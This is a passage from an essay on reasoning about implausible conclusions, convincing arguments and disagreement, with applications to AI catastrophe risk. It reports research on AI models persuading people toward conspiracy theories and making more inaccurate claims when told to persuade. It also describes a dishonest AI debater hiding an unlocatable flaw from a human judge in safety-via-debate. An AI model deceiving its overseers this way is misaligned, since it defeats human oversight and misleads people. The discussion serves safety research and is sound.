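If she gives each premise 99%, the chance that all three are true is 97%. That is still slightly less than her 99% confidence that there will be no flood, so the probability of a flood stays below one half. If she gives each premise 99.9%, the chance that all three are true is 99.7%, and she should expect a flood.

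She has not found a flaw in any of this. She is nearly certain that one of the three claims is false but doesn't know which, and that is reasonable. A bookkeeper whose accounts don't balance knows that some entry is wrong before she finds it. But the homeowner can't stay at 1% unless she was already certain that one of the premises was false.

Reversal also commits her to predictions. If the river does rise above four metres, she has to doubt the other two claims more, and her credence in each falls to 50%. If an engineer then shows her that the wall can't hold, her credence in the last claim falls to 8%, though it looked 90% likely on its own. She should then ask whether a hundred dry years really make her so sure that the water would miss her house. They don't if the river never passed four metres in that time, because the dry years were then evidence against the first claim only and can't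 support doubt about the others once that claim has come true.

### Knowing that an argument misleads

In his 2018 book *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that a person can find every step of an argument compelling, spend time on it without finding a flaw, and still know that the argument is misleading. In that case, he argues, she should not lower her confidence that the conclusion is false at all.

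He holds that people can still know even a controversial claim, such as that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone, after meeting a counterargument they can't answer. He then assumes that people should do what the facts they know give them decisive reason to do. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol, for example, normally shouldn't drink it. Finally, he holds that the fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion.

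Fantl also claims that a lack of expertise can help. An amateur can reason that an argument in a field she doesn't understand would look convincing to her whether or not it was good, and that an expert could probably find the mistake. One could object that an expert who found the same argument flawless ought to become less confident, so the amateur should too. Fantl replies that the amateur may have plenty of other support for her belief, as most people do for the belief that the Earth goes round the Sun. He concedes that she may lose her knowledge if she learns that the experts can't find a flaw either.

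Zeno's paradoxes are a good example for Fantl. In the fifth century BC, Zeno of Elea argued that motion is impossible. He reasoned that someone crossing a room must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. Nobody can finish an endless series of tasks, he concluded, so nobody can cross a room. People knew from experience that something was wrong with this argument. The usual modern answer is that infinitely many ever-shorter stretches can add up to a finite distance and take a finite time (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1), but mathematicians did not define such sums rigorously until the nineteenth century.

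The sorites paradox still has no agreed solution. Frances, in *Philosophical Proofs Against Common Sense*, gives a version about money. Anyone with less than one cent is not rich. If anyone with less than one cent is not rich, then anyone with less than two cents is not rich. Continue one cent at a time, and after a hundred trillion steps it follows that nobody with less than a trillion dollars is rich. People rightly reject the conclusion without knowing which step is false. Frances concludes that some of common sense must be false, because each step is also common sense and they can't all be true.

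An average doubt of one in a hundred trillion per step is enough to reject the conclusion of the sorites. By contrast, a credence of 0.05 in the conclusion of the four-premise argument about AI requires an average doubt of about 24% per premise. Someone with that credence can't think that every premise is nearly certain, even if she is unsure where the flaw lies.

Fantl's policy applies only to people who know that the argument misleads, and knowing feels much like being wrongly sure. Fantl accepts this difficulty but says that people can misapply any true conditional. For example, if a dish contains no peanuts, it is safe to serve to someone with a peanut allergy, but a cook who is wrong about the ingredients may kill a guest. Fantl's book isn't meant to explain how to tell when one knows, so a reader worried that her confidence is misplaced will get little help from it. She can do the calculation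 about the flood without settling whether she knows. The two approaches hardly differ for Zeno's argument, because someone who has just walked across a room is so sure that motion exists that the argument barely changes her confidence.

### From reversal to immunity

In a 1972 lecture in Cambridge, the logician Saul Kripke showed what can go wrong. Suppose I know that a claim is true. Then I can work out that any evidence against it is misleading, because it is evidence against a truth. I don't want misleading evidence to make me give up a true belief, so I should resolve now to ignore any evidence against the claim that I come across. This is the dogmatism paradox, in which plausible steps lead to the conclusion that knowing something entitles a person to ignore evidence against it.

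The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates this with a parked car. I know that my car is in the parking lot, but my reliable colleague Doug reports seeing a car just like it being towed away. Since my car is in the lot, I conclude that his report must be misleading. When the towing company phones, I conclude that the call must be misleading too. I then walk confidently to the lot, don't see my car, and dismiss that as well.

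Gilbert Harman, who first published the paradox, answered that new evidence can change what a person knows. Before Doug spoke, I may have known that any report like his would be misleading. After he has spoken, I may no longer know where my car is, so I am not entitled to dismiss him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who study knowledge accept some version of this answer. Michael Veber thinks it concedes too much, because people should never discard evidence, even when they have correctly identified it as misleading. Intelligence analysts in the Second World War, for instance, studied German propaganda for clues about shortages and rivalries.

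Kripke was not satisfied either. As *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) explains, he had been talking about a resolution made in advance, while the person still has the knowledge. He added that "sometimes the dogmatic strategy is a rational one". *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* defends such a strategy for someone who cares above all about keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones. It distinguishes what a person should do given the facts from what she should do given what she can tell. Given the facts, a sick woman with an unlabelled cure in front of her should drink it, though she has no reason to think so. In the same sense, I should ignore Doug if my car really is in the lot.

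The mistake is easier to see with credences. Suppose I start with a chance of one in 1,000 that someone has towed my car, and that Doug's report and the phone call are each 100 times more likely if the car has been towed than if it hasn't. If the two are independent, Doug's report raises the probability to about 9%, and the phone call then raises it to about 91%. This calculation uses my initial confidence only once. The dogmatist uses it again for each new piece of evidence, resetting the probability to one in 1,000 every time, so no number of reports could change his mind.

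The philosopher Thomas Kelly offers a way to spot this. His essay *Following the Argument Where It Leads* proposes that following an argument involves "modalized reasonableness", which roughly means that a person responds reasonably to the evidence she has and would also have responded reasonably to different evidence. Kelly doesn't think that following an argument always means accepting its conclusion. In *Common Sense as Evidence* (2008), he defends common sense against sceptics and against philosophers who deny that ordinary objects exist. But someone who would believe that her car was in the lot whatever she saw there isn't following the argument, even when the car is there. The homeowner can ask herself what she would have thought if her house had flooded ten times in the past century. If her answer would still have been 1%, she didn't base it on the dry years.

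### What people do with unbelievable conclusions

Psychologists have studied a related habit in the laboratory. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students short arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed, telling them to assume that the information given was true. One pair of premises was "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive". It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is obviously true. (The premises would also hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world.)

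The table gives the share of students who accepted each kind of conclusion.

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Both logic and belief made a large difference. The effect of belief remained in the third experiment, where the instructions put extra stress on logical necessity. This effect doesn't seem to come from a fixed division between logical and illogical people. Each student in that experiment saw two problems with a valid but unbelievable conclusion. Of the 16 who accepted one of these conclusions, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other.

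A student who thinks that all cigarettes are addictive is right to resist the argument about cigarettes, but wrong to doubt its logic, because the conclusion does follow. She should reject a premise instead. The first premise is easy to reject, since coffee is mildly addictive and cheap. With the invalid but believable arguments, people make a different error, unrelated to reversal. They accept a bad argument because they already agree with its conclusion.

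Evans and colleagues considered whether people check an argument's logic more carefully when they dislike its conclusion. Recordings of students thinking aloud gave this only slight support. The students talked about the conclusion without mentioning a premise in 43% of cases when it was believable and 38% when it was not, a difference too small to explain the results. Their approach to the problem mattered more. When students worked from the premises to the conclusion, they accepted 70% of the valid but unbelievable conclusions, compared with 30% when they talked only about the conclusion.

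In the 1983 results, students seemed better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusions were unbelievable, but later work has changed that interpretation. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found no such difference in general, although it may exist for some people, depending on their reasoning ability. In two experiments in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), people had to pick the valid argument from two shown side by side, and the bias did not appear. So belief may often affect how willing people are to call an argument valid without much affecting their grasp of the logic.

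Other psychologists doubt that logic and belief are opposed. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* reports an experiment in which people's credences fitted the rules of probability better than chance for most of the arguments, whether or not the premises were believable. Evans has since described a Bayesian approach in *Human Reasoning* (Over and Evans, 2024), on which people ordinarily reason from what they believe to conclusions that are more or less probable. Someone who reasons this way should let an unbelievable conclusion count against the premises. The students in 1983 may have been applying this sensible everyday habit to a task that required a different kind of reasoning.

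### Independent evidence

Rejecting a premise because the conclusion seems false is justified, rather than biased, if the confidence that the conclusion is false rests on evidence independent of the argument. A patent examiner can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part, however persuasive the inventor's drawings are, because a vast number of experiments unrelated to the design support the conservation of energy.

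Feeling certain that a conclusion is false is not enough to justify rejecting a premise. Before Copernicus, almost everyone was sure that the Earth stood still, and direct experience seemed to support them because they felt no motion. But a person on a smoothly moving Earth would feel no motion either, so this experience was about equally likely whether or not the Earth moved (a likelihood ratio close to 1). It should therefore have counted for very little against an argument that the Earth moves.

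The evidence must also be separate from what the reader has already used to judge the premises. If the homeowner had reached her 1% estimate mainly by trusting the flood wall, she couldn't then use that estimate as a further reason to trust the wall.

The reader in the earlier example gave each of the four premises about AI 0.95, assuming the earlier ones are true, but gave the conclusion only 0.10 because it sounded like the plot of a film. If the 0.10 rested on independent evidence, the same method would put her at about 37%. But screenwriters choose disasters because they are dramatic, and they have also made films about pandemics and nuclear war. They would make films about machines that kill people whether or not AI was dangerous. If the resemblance to a film is her only reason for the 0.10, she should set that number aside. Her credence in the conclusion should then be at least 0.80,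 unless she finds a reason to doubt a premise.

People who call an AI catastrophe absurd often have a better reason in mind, but it is never much like Moore's experience of his hand. Nobody has lived alongside an AI system powerful enough to destroy humanity, and such a catastrophe, unlike perpetual motion, would break no known law of physics. The fact that machines have never taken over shows that nobody had yet built such a system, but it is almost no evidence of what one would do. Experience with today's AI systems is more relevant, but it counts as evidence about particular premises, such as what goals these systems acquire.

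That leaves low starting probabilities taken from reference classes, such as the record of earlier technologies. These are independent of the argument, so a reader may use them to argue against its premises, but the result depends heavily on which cases she counts. Suppose she starts at 1% for the conclusion and gives each premise 0.95. After considering the argument, she should raise her probability for the conclusion to about 5%. If researchers learn to build such systems and no ban holds, the first two premises are true and her probability rises to about 9%. She must then be more than 90% sure that the systems will have safe goals or that people will catch the dangerous ones in time. Nearly all earlier technologies had no goals, so their record is a weak basis for such confidence.

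Someone who is certain of AI doom can make the same mistake by dismissing each new safety proposal because she already believes that nothing will work. She needs grounds for that belief that are independent of the proposals she is dismissing, and she should be able to describe a result that would make her less sure.

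## When a convincing argument is weak evidence

Someone can refuse to believe a conclusion even when she has no evidence against it and doubts no particular premise, because she doesn't trust the experience of being convinced. If arguments in some field convince her whether or not they are right, she learns very little from being convinced by another.

### Velikovsky and his rivals

Scott Alexander described this position in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (reposted in 2019). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a book that rewrites ancient history, and thought it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him too, and this went on for several more rounds.

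Alexander stopped being swayed by Velikovsky after he read other cranks. Some were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, and all seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories excluded one another. Noah's Flood can't be a memory of the fall of Atlantis and also of a change in the Earth's orbit. Most of these theories had to be false, yet all had seemed practically proven, so Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself, so he accepts what professors of archaeology say. If someone shows him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but not change his mind.

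### The likelihood ratio of being convinced

Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response, because if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, sounding convincing is no evidence. The observation here is that the reader found the case convincing, and its likelihood ratio is

P(she is convinced, if the conclusion is true) ÷ P(she is convinced, if the conclusion is false).

Suppose a reader thinks a conclusion has a 5% chance of being true, and she would find an argument for it convincing 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The ratio of those two rates is 1.5, so being convinced should raise her odds from 1:19 to 1.5:19, or about 7%. If she would be convinced 90% of the time either way, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 5%.

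| Chance of being convinced if the conclusion is false | Likelihood ratio | From 5% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 7% | 60% |
| 30% | 3 | 14% | 75% |
| 9% | 10 | 34% | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 83% | 99% |

(In every row, she has a 90% chance of being convinced if the conclusion is true.)

Reading the rival cranks let Alexander estimate how often false theories convinced him, which was nearly always. His sample was about right for his purpose, because he read only cranks good enough to find a publisher and an audience, and those are the ones readers come across. A false theory picked at random would probably have impressed him less.

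With the figures of 90% and 60%, an unconvincing argument is stronger evidence against the conclusion than a convincing one is for it. An argument would fail to convince her 10% of the time if the conclusion were true and 40% of the time if it were false, a ratio of one to four, so a failure lowers her probability for the conclusion from 5% to 1.3%. If a claim has had able defenders for years and their best case is still poor, that is evidence against the claim.

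The blogger dkl9 objects in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023) that it takes work to make a false claim convincing, and that for many false claims an ordinary clever person can't do it. The ratio should therefore usually be above 1, and anyone for whom it isn't is "convinced by the wrong things". That seems right as a general rule. Alexander would presumably answer that in ancient history he is convinced by the wrong things and knows it.

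But he also says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the person arguing with him was right, which goes further than the calculation allows. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a 5% credence at 5% rather than reducing it to zero.

The ratio also applies only to the feeling of being convinced. If a book says that an eclipse darkened Babylon in a certain year, an astronomer can calculate whether one did, and the result is separate evidence with its own likelihood ratio. A reader who can check such claims has less need for helplessness.

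### How false conclusions come to sound good

One reason a convincing argument can be weak evidence is that people hire advocates. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He can make only true statements, but he chooses which ones. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds really are more likely to have blue stamps. If there are enough signs to choose from, he can make almost any box sound promising.

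Yudkowsky's answer is that a listener should take account of how the speaker chose what to report, as well as the report itself. His example is a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. The chance that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything. Three possible speakers show how much it varies:

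| How the speaker chose what to report | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three tosses before looking at any results | 89% |
| Wanted the coin to seem to favour heads, and named three of the heads | 59% |
| Named every toss that came up heads | 6% |

The second speaker can do this whenever at least three heads come up, which happens about 70% of the time even with a coin that favours tails. The third speaker has in effect reported seven tails.

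Readers of the post discussed how to listen to someone who would argue for the same side whatever the facts were. One suggested comparing the arguer's case with the case a listener would expect him to make if the evidence for and against a diamond were evenly balanced. Yudkowsky added that the listener's confidence should rise as the arguer keeps finding new points and drop sharply when he stops, because she then knows he has no more.

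Selection can also happen without dishonesty. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere gives this as a main reason for distrusting very high estimates of the risk. He put the chance of doom at around 10% and thought that people who put it at 80% had gone wrong somewhere. In his view, a small and intelligent community had spent years producing convincing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments.

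He quotes a discussion in his forecasting group in which someone drew a comparison with Christian apologists. Many more people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so the arguments for it tend to look stronger, even to a fair-minded reader. Similarly, someone whose first reaction to the argument about AI is that the chance must be below one in a million will probably work on something else rather than spend years arguing against it. The few objections they do make will be easy to answer, because nobody has developed them.

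Suppose 1,000 capable people hear the argument and 100 are convinced. If half of those 100 write about it, and 1% of the others do, there will be 50 authors in favour and 9 against. A newcomer who reads all of them will see a majority of more than five to one, although nine in ten of those who heard the argument were not convinced. As the forecaster in Sempere's group pointed out, this doesn't make a view false, since the people who wrote detailed defences of evolution against creationists had a similar advantage. But members of such a community would feel they were winning the argument whether or not they were right.

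A commenter replied that critics of AI risk may well have put in more effort overall, but that this effort was shallower, enough to write an editorial or win an argument at work. He also thought that an imbalance matters less as a field gets older, because the thousandth new argument is less likely than the tenth to change the overall assessment. Outside these circles, the social pressure goes the other way, since a machine uprising sounds ridiculous. All three points have some merit. The imbalance is also smaller than it was in 2023, now that philosophers such as Thorstad publish long academic critiques and companies that sell AI have an obvious interest in reassuring arguments.

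### The limits Alexander sets, and what the policy costs

Alexander trusts his own reasoning except on "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". He thinks most people need a broader exception, because politicians and con men could otherwise talk them into anything. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies. People complain about these doctors and also complain that 50 to 90% of medical studies are wrong, and he thinks this error rate is why the doctors ignore new studies. But he is glad that some people never learn to distrust convincing arguments. They are more likely to become terrorists or to follow Velikovsky, but only they can discover that a belief everyone shares is false.

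Alexander takes AI risk seriously and doesn't extend the policy to it. Someone who wants to extend it has to show that, as with Atlantis, false arguments about AI convince her about as often as true ones. Reading more than one side would help her find out. If she finds a confident case for doom and a confident case for safety equally irresistible, she is in Alexander's position.

Falling back on experts also makes the policy less safe than it looks. A law student who commented on the repost had read about eugenics in the United States and found very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. In *Buck v. Bell*, the Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law with only one justice dissenting. A citizen who distrusted clever arguments would have been right to resist these, but if she had then adopted the view of the most prestigious people available, as Alexander does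 in archaeology, she would have accepted the arguments anyway.

A more serious objection is that the policy blocks true warnings too, since someone who can't tell them from false ones ignores both. Alexander loses almost nothing if he is wrong about the Bronze Age, but ignoring a true warning about a flood or an epidemic could do great harm. According to a rule for hazardous work given in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Being unable to judge an argument doesn't make the failure it warns of less likely. A reader who started at 5% and declined to update still has a 5% risk to deal with, and goes wrong only if she treats "this argument didn't move me" as "there is nothing to worry about".

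The policy also leaves people with whatever they already believed. A reader who starts at 1% and another who starts at 60% can hear every argument on both sides without moving closer to agreement. Alexander expects ordinary people to protect themselves by rejecting whatever sounds weird, but he notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. Many initial beliefs come from arguments that the reader heard earlier and was no better at judging. To be consistent, she has to discount those too, or she will believe whichever side she heard first.

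Sempere worried that he had put himself in this position and could no longer learn from other people's arguments. He listed other ways he might still change his mind, none of which requires judging whether a clever argument is sound: making predictions and seeing whose views did best, trying the newest models himself, and listening to people he had independent reasons to trust.

Finally, people can use the policy selectively. Yudkowsky warned that they can dismiss any argument they dislike by saying "that argument was filtered". Someone who is annoyed by an opposing argument usually knows the subject and has already heard her own side's best points. She has no reason to think the speaker is hiding more evidence in her favour, so the opposing argument still counts as evidence. The warning about filters is for people who are new to a question and have heard only one side.

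She can test herself by imagining an equally convincing argument for the other side. If a good article arguing that AI is safe would lower her estimate from 5% to 2%, dividing her odds by about 2.6, then an equally good article arguing that AI is dangerous should multiply her odds by the same factor and raise her estimate from 5% to 12%. If she would stay at 5% after the second article, she is using helplessness to protect a conclusion.

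### What AI persuaders show

Researchers can now roughly estimate the ratio through experiments in which the same AI model argues for truths and for falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then talked to a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

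The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. When it argued for conspiracy theories, average belief in them rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and when it argued against them, belief fell by 12.1 points. The difference in size was not significant, so being persuaded was almost no evidence that these people had heard the truth. They even rated the arguments for the conspiracies as slightly stronger than the arguments against them.

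Very large changes of mind were a little more informative. Of those who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If someone is equally likely to meet either version of the AI and moves that far, there is about a 70% chance that she met the debunking one.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to recognise a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with an AI model. In the early conversations, the model consistently argued for the right answer with some people and the wrong answer with others. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, people came to trust the helpful model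 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, though Jones and colleagues regard the two as equally persuasive. Alexander had feedback of a sort because the cranks contradicted one another, but a reader who meets only one crank gets none.

If truth makes so little difference, people may be responding to fluent, friendly conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in two experiments in *Just the Facts*. For the first, they recruited people who already believed a conspiracy theory, with an average belief of about 82 out of 100, and had GPT-4 argue against it. They removed or changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

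| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard version, with evidence and reasons | 10.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants hear that it is a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants hear that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

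This experiment had 1,290 participants, including some in two further groups that tested how to measure belief. Only the last version in the table did clearly worse than the standard one. There, the AI told stories, used analogies and appealed to emotion, but made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

A second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, tested whether conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single message written for the individual participant, and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Of the people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% finished below it after the full conversation.

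The first experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about half the standard effect, so a friendly manner may still help a little. The instruction to avoid evidence removed facts, sources and reasoning all at once. Because the AI always argued against the conspiracy theory, this study can't show whether true facts work better than invented ones.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study, in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers also checked the accuracy of some 467,000 claims. Models were more persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence than when instructed to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. The instruction to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple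 instruction to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the individual never added as much as one point.

The more persuasive versions were also less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced about 30% inaccurate claims, compared with 16% on average. The psychologist David Rand, who worked on all the studies just described except the one on bad advisers, told Scientific American that a bot that runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws".

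The false claims don't seem to be why these models were persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it did not become more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. So people seem to respond to specific, relevant statements that look like evidence. Fluency without such statements persuades people much less, and whether the statements are true matters little to a listener who can't check them.

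Truth affects persuasion more when the speaker has to make accurate claims. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told an ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, and still lowered belief by about the same amount as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. But some people still moved towards the conspiracy, because the model picked suggestive truths and left out the context, as Yudkowsky's arguer does with the blue stamp.

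### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Readers can't rely on checking facts when an argument is too long to check, a problem AI safety researchers ran into while studying debate. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems could argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. If one system defends a false answer, the other points to a faulty step in its argument. They then argue about just that step, and keep narrowing the dispute until it is simple enough for the judge to settle.

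Debate works only if the honest debater can find the step that fails. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano explained in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020) that a dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake without knowing where the mistake is. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to point to the mistake, because every step he challenges looks fine.

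Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far too long. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime. To prove it, he divides the possible factors up to its square root into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater challenges one range, and the dishonest debater divides it again. They repeat this until they reach a single candidate, which the judge can test by division, but it almost certainly won't be a factor.

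In this example, the honest debater could show the judge the quick test, but in other cases he may have nothing so simple to offer. Fantl would let the debater keep believing that the argument is misleading, because he knows its conclusion is false. But the judge doesn't know that, and can't reject every long argument that might hide a mistake, because many correct arguments are just as long.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way around this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, divides its claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives each step a probability and doesn't have to identify which one is false. The prover then picks a step and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process for that step.

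In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The prover can't improve on these estimates because it doesn't know where the factor is. The exchange works roughly like a bet at fair odds. If the prover says that 99.9% is too low for some range, it will gain very little 999 times in 1,000 and lose heavily the other time. A thousand doubts of 0.1% add up to 1, so by Adams's inequality the steps no longer guarantee the conclusion any credence.

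Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computing power as its opponent. An important assumption is that the honest side has a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps would not overturn the conclusion. The argument from a thousand ranges isn't stable. A prover who used it would lose even if the number really was prime, because the estimator could again estimate 99.9% for each range and be wrong by too little for anyone to show it.

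The same idea applies when a reader can't find the mistake in a long argument about AI. She can ask how much doubt per step would make the conclusion unlikely, instead of looking for the false step. If the argument has only four premises, the doubts have to be large, and she should be able to say something about where they come from. If it needs a thousand separate steps, an average doubt of 0.1% per step is enough, and nobody can be expected to explain doubts that small.

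## Doubting one's own judgement and deferring to others

Someone who finds an argument convincing may become less sure of it when she realises how tired she is, or learns that equally capable people have read it and disagree. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is rather than about the matter itself.

### The pilot short of oxygen

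The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a version of the standard case, in which a pilot called Aisha is flying a small unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads her gauges and maps, does the calculation, and concludes that she has. Her readings do make this 99% likely. Then she notices that she is flying high enough that lack of oxygen could impair her reasoning while leaving her feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

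Her altitude is not evidence of what is in the tank. But if she is as likely to get the answer wrong as right, she would conclude "enough" half the time whether or not there was enough, so her conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1. She should return to her fallback probability, which may still be quite high if she remembers filling the tank.

Christensen (2010) argues in *Higher-Order Evidence* that evidence that a person's reasoning may be faulty should lower her confidence in her original conclusion. In one of his examples, a volunteer learns that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. She works out that Ferdinand is not a bull and feels certain of it. Then the experimenters tell her that her coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get nearly every such puzzle wrong without noticing. Going by the drug alone, her answer has about a 20% chance of being right,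 so her confidence should fall substantially, even though her logic was faultless. A friend who knows all the same facts but drank ordinary coffee has no reason to lower her own confidence.

Christensen concedes that even a perfect reasoner would have to believe less than logic supports if she got strong but misleading evidence that she was impaired. His view also requires people to set aside the reasoning that is in doubt. Otherwise Aisha could argue that the thin air isn't affecting her because she got the right answer, and that she knows the answer is right because she did the calculation.

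### Keeping the two levels apart

The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks this drawback is too serious to accept. Suppose Aisha's readings entail that she has enough fuel. They still entail it after she looks at the altimeter. If rational people believe what their evidence entails, telling her to suspend judgment means telling her to break a rule of rationality. One could add an exception to the rule for pilots short of oxygen, but Aisha might then get evidence that she was misapplying the exception. That would call for another exception, and so on without end.

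Lasonen-Aarnio is one of several philosophers who defend what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls level-splitting. On this view, Aisha should stay confident that she has enough fuel, because her readings support that conclusion. But because of the altitude, she should also believe that her readings probably don't support it.

Sophie Horowitz argues that this combination is usually irrational. Suppose Aisha does ten such calculations on ten flights and stays confident of each answer. She can then conclude that all ten are right. A pilot who is right half the time would get all ten right only about once in a thousand tries, so Aisha seems to have excellent evidence that thin air doesn't affect her, even though she hasn't checked a single answer. Horowitz allows exceptions where a person can predict that her evidence will point away from the truth, but ordinary cases of tiredness or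 thin air aren't among them.

A reader of the four-premise argument about AI can make the opposite mistake of being less confident than she thinks her evidence warrants. If she says that her evidence supports an 80% chance of catastrophe but that she believes the chance is 5%, Horowitz's kind of objection applies to her too. She can consistently say instead that the argument *seems* to support 80%, but that she is a poor judge of such arguments and therefore doubts her evidence supports anything like 80%. This commits her to a claim about her own reliability, and she should be able to give grounds for it as good as Aisha's altimeter.

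### What disagreement can tell two people

Other people's opinions are the most common grounds for doubting one's own judgement. Christensen imagines two friends who always split the restaurant bill in their heads and have been right equally often when they disagreed. This time, one gets $43 and the other $45. He thinks each should now be about equally confident in the two answers, because one of them has made a mistake and neither has any reason to think it was the other.

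In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a much stronger result. Suppose two people start with the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's credences in some claim, meaning that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows hers, and so on. Then their credences must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence.

For example, a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and Ann and Bob both start at 50% for each possibility. Ann privately sees two tosses, both heads, and announces that she is 80% confident the coin favours heads. Bob privately sees one head and two tails and announces 33%. Each can work out from the other's number what the other saw. Together they have seen three heads and two tails, so both move to 67%, which is not the average of their numbers. If Bob had also seen two heads, both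 would have announced 80% and then moved to 94%.

Real disputes meet almost none of these conditions. *Epistemic modesty* (2017), a blog post, starts from the ideal case of someone who shares your prior and is exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as you. Few people ever meet such a person. MacAskill and Ord disagreed about the prior itself. When someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, nobody can infer their evidence from the number the way Ann and Bob could. People also doubt one another's rationality. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk "not grounded on science", as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Aumann's theorem therefore doesn't show that Huang or Hinton is irrational for disagreeing.

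### Modesty and its critics

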